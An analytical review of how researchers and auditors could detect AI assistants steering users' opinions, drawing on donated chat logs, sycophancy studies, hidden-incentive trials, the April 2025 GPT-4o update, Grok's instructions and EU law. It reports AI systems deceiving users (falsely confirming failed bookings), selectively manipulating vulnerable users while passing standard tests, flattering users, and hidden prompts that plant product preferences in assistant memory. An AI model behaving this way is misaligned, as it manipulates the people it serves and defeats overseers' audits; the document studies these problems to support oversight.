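The share of rated conversations with these problems also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Different users may also be giving ratings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are problematic, and 400 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, the problematic share rises from 5% to 8.3%, although the number of problematic conversations is still 50.

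### Following individuals through donated histories

The Claude analysis looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show how many people were affected. Suppose each user has 460 conversations. If severe distortion of reality occurred at random in 0.076% of conversations, about 30% of users would experience it at least once. If the same number of distorted conversations were concentrated among users who had 50 each, fewer than 1% of users would experience it. The second case would be a much greater concern for drift, because each affected user would have the same kind of conversation repeatedly.

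Researchers can follow individuals if people donate their chat histories. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people in the US and four European countries to request their data under European privacy law and share their conversations. The histories ran from December 2022 to January 2026 and contained 138,000 conversations, an average of 461 per person. Public collections are much less suitable for this. In WildChat, for example, nearly 95% of users had only one conversation.

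GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and its labels matched human labels about 77% of the time on average. The donors began using ChatGPT for a wider range of subjects. The share who treated it as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. After the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which people took up a suggestion or follow-up question from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

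Karnam and colleagues call this last change a rise in "steering", but the term only means that the user went along with a direction ChatGPT proposed, such as accepting an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list. The rise doesn't show that people became more compliant. Users accepted about 43% of ChatGPT's suggestions over the whole period. If that rate had stayed constant while ChatGPT made more suggestions, the number of conversations with an accepted suggestion would still have risen.

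The recruitment criteria could also exaggerate the trends. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon gave it up. If people who dislike confiding in a chatbot tend to stop using it, the remaining users will seem increasingly attached to it even if no individual has changed. Comparing each person's later conversations with their earlier ones would help, but would still leave out people who quit.

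### Why logs can't show an induced shift

Even complete conversation histories reveal little about most people's political opinions. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million public conversations. Most of it was practical, such as asking what a policy meant or drafting a letter to an agency. In WildChat, 3.3% of conversations were political, and the user stated a position in 8.2% of those, or about 1 in 370 of all conversations. At this rate, someone with 461 conversations would state a political position about once, but an auditor would need at least two statements on the same subject to see a change.

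The opinions people voice depend on events. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans' political conversations became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme, while those in other countries showed no comparable change. People who already held extreme opinions may just have started to express them, which an analyst comparing October with November could mistake for a change in their opinions. Zu warns against treating such conversations as ready-made data on attitudes.

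Logs also have no comparison group, because people who don't use the assistant don't appear in them. In the carbon tax example at the start, an auditor could at best use logs to measure the 4 points of drift, not the 1 point that the assistant caused. Comparing heavy users with light ones wouldn't solve this, since people choose how much to use the assistant.

People whose views are already changing may also look for different conversations. Suppose a woman's brother loses his job at a power station, and she begins to doubt the carbon tax. She asks an assistant for the arguments against it, and a month later she tells it that she opposes the tax. Her chat history would look the same as if the assistant had talked her out of supporting it. Asking donors about their opinions every month would show when their views began to change, but the data would still not include her brother's job loss.

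### What logs are useful for

Logs are the best way to measure how often something happens. For example, they could show how often people raise a policy like the one in Kalla's experiment during ordinary use. Going by Zu's figures, political conversations seem to be uncommon for most people. That makes a large average effect on political opinion less likely, but it isn't evidence about the minority who discuss politics every day.

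Logs also reveal problems too rare for most experiments to detect. If 300 people each had 20 conversations in a trial, only four or five of these conversations would involve severe distortion of reality at the rate found on Claude. That is too few to study, and an ethics board would probably stop the trial if there were many more. The Claude analysis found over a thousand such conversations in a week.

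Researchers can also use logs to choose which features of an assistant to test. The donated histories show people following ChatGPT's suggestions more often, so an experimenter could turn off those suggestions for a randomly chosen half of a group of users. If the other half ended up discussing more political subjects and their opinions moved further, the suggestions would be at least partly responsible. Since Claude mostly distorted people's picture of reality by agreeing with them, researchers could also randomly assign some users a version that asks for evidence before agreeing, then check several weeks later how strongly each group holds the beliefs it discussed.

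## Whether audits can identify an engagement target or another objective

With memory on, ChatGPT's election answers leaned slightly toward each user's own party. An auditor who observes only this lean can't tell what caused it. Training on user approval could produce it, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Training for return visits could also produce it, if people come back more often to an assistant that agrees with them. The lean could also come from an attempt to personalise answers. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on what GPT-6 should do when a user wants it to be conservative: "it should reflect you".

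Users also disagree about the cause of flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many people believed ChatGPT flattered them because of a business decision to keep them using it. Others thought the flattery was a by-product of training on the judgements of people who like agreement.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulative chatbot behaviour without reference to the maker's intent, because it is often unclear whether anyone designed the behaviour. An audit for steering doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company intended either, but it does have to show that the shift in users' opinions or preferences occurs because it serves the target.

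### What each target predicts

The table shows what an auditor would expect to find if a single explanation accounted for most of an assistant's influence.

| Explanation | Where shifts occur | Users with opposed views |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | Wherever the shift earns better ratings | Move in opposite directions |
| Engagement | Wherever the shift raises return visits | Move in opposite directions |
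| Personalisation | Wherever the assistant knows the user's tastes, even if nobody gains | Move in opposite directions, or stay where they are |
| Owner's ideology | On subjects the owner cares about | Move in the same direction |
| Sales | Only where a sponsor or the company's own products gain | Move toward the same product |
| Slant in the training text, with no target involved | Wherever the text is slanted | Move in the same direction |

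Training for approval and training for engagement would produce the same answers to most questions, so the useful test cases are those where the answers would differ. In the earlier example of a news assistant, training on immediate ratings would discourage the tiresome, alarming stories, while training on visits over three months would favour them. Training on ratings would favour a complete answer to a simple question more than training on visits would, because the answer earns approval but gives the user no reason to return.

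An assistant personalising its answer for a user who opposes a carbon tax might begin with the cost to drivers, but it has no reason to change its estimate of how far the tax cuts emissions. If the estimate depends on the user's politics, an approval or engagement target is a better explanation than personalisation. Differences in how firmly the facts are stated are harder to classify, and the answers mostly differed in this way when simulated users with different politics asked ChatGPT and Grok factual questions.

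An owner's ideology and slanted training text both push all users in the same direction. Comparing rival assistants helps a little in telling these causes apart, because companies train on similar text but have different owners. In the forced-choice test before the 2026 midterms, an OpenAI model nearly always picked Democrats and a Grok model nearly always picked Republicans. Shared training text can't explain the difference, but either company's choices could, and those choices might not have been political.

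An auditor could test the engagement explanation on 40 topics. For each topic, the auditor would measure how far the assistant moves users' opinions and, in a separate randomised trial, how much the same shift raises return visits. If engagement is the target, the two measurements should be correlated. With 40 topics, the correlation would have to reach about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level, and noise in either measurement would make it look weaker than it is. Outsiders would struggle to run 40 such trials, but a company could use its own records of which users returned.

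Many real targets are also mixtures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training a chatbot in public use. The chatbot's main reward comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Models trained on records of real conversations to predict users' behaviour provide extra rewards, but the developers gave these models a supporting role because the records were noisy. An assistant trained this way might fit the approval row on one subject and the engagement row on another.

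### Training models that differ only in their target

The best-controlled test is to train copies of one model toward different targets and give every copy the same audit. If researchers repeat each training run several times, they can distinguish the effect of the target from random variation between runs.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did part of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now old. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, marked the best-rated with a thumbs up and the worst-rated with a thumbs down, and trained the model to produce more like those with a thumbs up. The next round started with the newly trained model.

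Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model learned to respond to a failed booking tool by claiming that the booking had gone through, or by asking whether the user really wanted to travel in bad weather. When users asked political questions, it inferred their views and came to agree with even the most extreme ones, though it had already agreed with users fairly often before training.

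In a therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Their background text implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else. An audit with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no gameable users. It would take about 150 users to reduce that chance to 5%.

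The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data during training improved their test scores but did little to change their manipulative behaviour. Williams and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning privately and found that it mostly justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. So asking an assistant what it is trying to achieve, or reading its reasoning, may not reveal its target.

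The simulated users gave whatever kind of feedback the researchers had specified, so the experiment can't show how often real ratings have these effects. It also compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so it doesn't distinguish training for approval from training for return visits.

#### Why approval can amplify agreement

A reward model predicts people's preferences among answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training an assistant to score well on a reward model increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the assistant's highest-scoring answers before this training.

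In a simplified version, the assistant can only agree or disagree with the user, and all answers of the same kind earn the same reward. If a share p of the original answers agree, the share after training is

p × e^(βg) ÷ (p × e^(βg) + 1 − p)

Here g is the extra reward for agreeing and β is how strongly training optimizes for reward. If 40% of the original answers agree and βg is 1, training raises the share to 64%. If agreeing instead reduces the reward by the same amount, so that βg is −1, training lowers the share from 40% to 20%.

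This suggests a test for anyone with access to the reward model. The auditor writes pairs of answers that differ only in which side of the carbon tax they favour, then checks which answer scores higher for supporters and for opponents. In a system like the one in *CharacterFlywheel*, the auditor could score the pairs separately with the preference model and with each behaviour model. If only the model that predicts return visits rewards the slant, the auditor has good evidence that engagement is responsible. Retraining without that model would be the final check. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found that, across several models and datasets, the average difference in reward predicted which way behaviour shifted.

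#### Sycophancy from earlier in training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy as it develops during training, using models whose developers have published every stage. Most of it appeared in pre-training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences came later and was not the main source, which challenges the idea that user approval is the main cause of sycophancy.

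The two papers can both be right, because one explains how preference training can amplify agreement and the other traces where the agreement came from in particular models. Commercial assistants may also have had stronger preference training than the open models.

Finding the source in supervised fine-tuning wouldn't clear a company of steering, because developers choose the example answers. They might choose warm, agreeable examples because earlier versions with that tone kept more users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* makes the related point that blaming preferences shifts attention from developers' decisions to users.

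#### When the model can't tell users apart

Williams and colleagues' model could pick out vulnerable users because it had background information about them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies training on satisfaction when some users are at fault in the situation they describe and others aren't. The paper separates two ways training could make a model endorse more people who are at fault. The model might become readier to endorse everyone, as the title suggests, or it might get worse at distinguishing the two groups.

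The predictions in the table depend on what the assistant knows about its users. Engagement training should move opposed users in opposite directions only if the assistant can tell which side they are on. Suppose 70% of users favour a carbon tax, everyone returns more often after an answer they agree with, and the assistant knows nothing about individual users. Training for return visits would then push every answer toward support for the tax, and an auditor could wrongly attribute this slant to the owner's ideology. The auditor could test this by repeating the audit with accounts that reveal their users' politics. If the slant then reverses for opponents of the tax, engagement or approval is a more likely objective than ideology.

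### Testing a hidden incentive on people

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about a target by choosing one themselves. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) reports the PUPPET study, in which 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 turns. Participants rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional support", from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

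Four of the six groups talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive. The harmful incentives were to make users dependent on the chatbot, encourage overwork, extract private information, promote spending or push a preferred worldview. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as encouraging users to seek support from people they know. Harmful and prosocial chatbots could use at most one tactic per turn from the same list, which included flattery, guilt and appeals to authority. In half of the groups, the chatbot was personalised with information about the participant's personality, values and circumstances.

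The table shows the average change in ratings, in the direction of the incentive where there was one.

| Hidden incentive | Generic chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None (both groups combined) | +1.4 | +1.4 |

The harmful incentives moved people by about 0.45 SD, while the effect of the prosocial ones was indistinguishable from zero. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with many of the prosocial statements, which left little room for their agreement to increase. Harmful instructions may therefore not be inherently more persuasive.

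Personalisation made no significant difference, but the study could have missed a moderate one. For the harmful incentives, the 95% confidence interval for its effect, calculated from the figures, is about −4 to +5 points. An auditor who compared these chatbots with and without personal information could easily have found no difference, although both versions were steering people.

The study's comparison between groups with and without an incentive is less reliable than it looks. The researchers report an average shift of 5.8 points across the four groups with an incentive, significantly above the 1.4 points in the groups without one. But the mean of the four averages in the table is only about 4.2 points if the groups were of similar size, as the reported tests imply. The difference between harmful and prosocial incentives is much larger and doesn't depend on the 5.8 figure.

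#### Detecting the shift from the conversation

The researchers also scored the conversations on nine measures from earlier research on detecting manipulation, such as truthfulness, deception and manipulative tactics, to test whether the scores could predict how far each person's rating moved. Only overall persuasiveness had a significant correlation with the size of the shift. The correlation was 0.137, so persuasiveness accounted for about 2% of the variation.

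Language models did better when the researchers showed them the conversation and the person's first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this accuracy may come from the first rating, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. The typical error was 20 to 22 points, compared with about 22 points for guessing the average change every time. The paper's abstract says that models underestimate belief shifts, but two of the four models overestimated them on average.

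In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, the number of manipulative tactics was also a poor predictor of how far opinions moved. An auditor might see from a transcript that an assistant keeps recommending expensive products, but surveys are still the better way to find out whether users were persuaded.

PUPPET tested known incentives, so it could score shifts in the direction each one favored. An outside auditor without that knowledge could use its five harmful incentives as a checklist and measure whether an assistant moves people toward spending, disclosure, dependence, overwork or one worldview. Shifts only toward spending would suggest a sales target. But the averages above cover only the minutes after one conversation, and PUPPET avoided high-stakes topics to protect participants.

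### Changes that companies have already made

When a company changes its assistant's training or instructions, auditors can compare behaviour before and after. This is a *natural experiment*, in which an event outside the researchers' control serves as the treatment. The comparison gives evidence about the target only if the company changed little else at the same time.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

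OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature also seemed to make the problem worse in some cases. The update had done well in automated tests and a small user trial, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

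This is unusually direct evidence about a commercial assistant, because the company itself linked the behaviour to a reward. It fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation five months earlier. But OpenAI had made several changes at once and said that their combination might have caused the flattery. Only OpenAI could retrain the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. Because thumbs-up ratings measure approval, the case also doesn't show that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to bring people back.

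The update was available for too short a time for researchers to learn much about its effect on opinions. The 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Karnam and colleagues together averaged about 120 conversations a day over the whole period. At that rate, they would have about 480 conversations in four days, perhaps enough to measure a large rise in flattery. Only about 19 of those would be political if the share matched Zu's 3.9%. Researchers would have needed a survey already under way to detect a change in opinions, and any effect of four days' use would probably have been small.

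#### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and it began publishing the instructions. In July, the published instructions included a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, and xAI removed the line.

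xAI later gave a different cause for the July posts. It said that a code change had restored some old instructions, which told Grok to keep its replies engaging and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. By xAI's account, Grok had reinforced users' own leanings, including hate speech, in order to engage them. Anyone looking only at the posts might have blamed the owner's ideology, while the company's explanation was closer to engagement. The company also had an interest in which explanation people believed.

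Instructions are easier to audit than training because researchers can delete a line and ask the question again. To test two suspect lines, they could run the same model on the same posts with both lines, with neither, and with each alone. xAI's account would be more credible if the hostile replies appeared only with the instruction to be engaging, and less credible if they appeared only with the line about political incorrectness. But published instructions may be incomplete. xAI said the trouble in July came from instructions that reached Grok through other code.

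#### Advertising

Advertising allows a more precise test, because sponsors pay to promote particular products starting on particular dates. CJR reports that OpenAI's advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks of launch. When OpenAI announced the pilot, it said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that its more expensive subscriptions would have no ads.

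An auditor could check the first claim using the second. Suppose a shoe company starts advertising in March. In accounts with ads, ChatGPT recommends its shoes in 20% of answers in February and 26% in April. In accounts without ads, the share rises from 20% to 23%, perhaps because of good reviews. The extra rise is

(26 − 20) − (23 − 20) = 3 percentage points

The auditor would need about 6,000 answers for each type of account in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The accounts would also have to use the same model, because a better model might recommend different shoes for other reasons. Repeating the test with companies that started advertising in different months would make coincidence less likely.

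A shift toward a product can come from companies other than the assistant's maker. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies in 14 industries hiding prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies used these prompts to tell assistants to remember them as trusted sources or to recommend their products first. An auditor who tested real accounts might mistake the effect of these prompts for a sales target set by the maker, so the test would be worth repeating with memory off.

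Sponsors can also influence what users ask next. Shi and colleagues mention a conversational search service that was testing "sponsored follow-up questions". An audit that scored only the answers would miss these questions. People often take up an assistant's suggestions, so auditors should record them along with the answers.

### What outsiders cannot see

An outside auditor can show that an assistant's behaviour fits one target better than another, and can sometimes rule a target out. For example, if recommendations don't change after the assistant gains sponsors, advertising is unlikely to have a large effect on them. Showing that a target caused a shift usually requires information that only the company has.

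A complete description of the training objective would show what was rewarded, but it could miss steering that comes from choosing which version to launch. Suppose a company trains ten versions of an assistant purely for accuracy, tries each on some of its users, and launches the version that brings the most people back. The versions differ by chance in how agreeable they are. If agreeableness alone determined return visits, the launched version would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more agreeable than a typical version. Repeating this with each new model could make the assistant steadily more agreeable, even though nobody trained it for engagement.

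Records of these trials would show what the company measured and which results it used to decide on the launch. Holding back a randomly chosen group of users from an update would be even more useful, because comparing their opinions with those of updated users would measure how much the update shifts opinions in ordinary use. Detecting an effect as small as the one Kalla measured takes thousands of people per group, which is impractical for most academics but a tiny fraction of a large assistant's users.

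Outsiders can occasionally find traces of a company's decisions. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the code of Microsoft Copilot's web page suggested that a separate layer, apparently added in May 2024, was blocking answers about elections. The code couldn't show why Microsoft had added the layer.

### Data access under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can require very large platforms and search engines to share internal data with researchers studying "systemic risks", which include risks to elections and civic debate. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. They give examples of data that researchers might request, including data used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests on new features. An audit for steering needs records like these. A national regulator vets the researchers,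 who must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets.

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Stanusch and colleagues give Copilot in Microsoft's search engine Bing as an example of a chatbot within a designated service. Grok's replies on X are a similar case, since X is also designated. A stand-alone assistant is harder to classify because the DSA was written for services that carry their users' content, whereas an assistant generates its own.

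A search feature may bring an assistant under the law. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the Commission has to designate the service before researchers can get access to its data. If it designated only the search feature, researchers and OpenAI could still disagree about whether the designation covered ordinary conversations, which would contain most of the personal advice.

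The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator that can prove the effect may therefore not need to identify the objective. It would still have to show that the assistant used such a technique and that significant harm resulted or was likely, which would be difficult for a shift of one or two points in users' opinions on a carbon tax.

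### Simulated accounts, covert trials and consent

Auditors without access to company data depend on methods that may break the company's rules. Simulated users give false information by design, and many services' terms forbid fake accounts or automated queries. The company can sue, or it can close the accounts and end a study after auditors have spent months building up the accounts' histories.

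Criminal law is also a concern in the United States. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, explain that the danger from the main computer-misuse law has receded. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, and the Justice Department said a year later that it would avoid charging good-faith security research. An audit of political opinions might not count as security research, however, and fraud laws are a separate risk. The broadest of these, the wire fraud statute, requires

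- a deception that matters to the victim
- an intent to defraud
- the use of interstate communications, which some courts infer from any use of the internet
- a scheme that would cost the victim money or property if it succeeded.

The Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property, and an assistant's optimisation target could count as such information. An auditor who poses as a conservative to identify that target might therefore be taking property from the company, though this isn't obvious. Xiao and colleagues point to a case about undercover reporters in which an appeals court held that a scheme to expose bad practices was not fraudulent. The ruling offers auditors some reassurance, but they can't know beforehand whether they will find any. The paper also warns that officials who dislike a line of research could use fraud laws against it, a risk that seems greatest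 for audits of political content.

Deceiving a chatbot is easier to justify ethically than deceiving people. In one study that Xiao and colleagues describe, 102 fake accounts connected with more than 8,000 real Facebook users who didn't know the accounts were fake. When a simulated user talks to an assistant, usually no other person is involved.

Covert trials deceive people. PUPPET's participants agreed to take part without knowing that their chatbot might have an agenda, and the researchers explained this afterwards, with approval from an ethics board. A longer trial would delay the explanation by weeks or months, which might be too late to undo the effect. In a study of biased autocomplete assistants, people's opinions stayed shifted even when researchers told them about the bias immediately after they finished writing. These problems limit how strong an incentive researchers can ethically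 test, especially in a trial that trains an assistant to maximise return visits, since its purpose would be to find out whether the assistant harms people.

Using volunteers' own accounts avoids fake identities and hidden incentives, but people may not know what they are agreeing to share. CJR describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request. About 28% contained information that EU law classes as sensitive. Auditors should show volunteers their stored memories before asking for consent, and let them remove anything they want to keep private.
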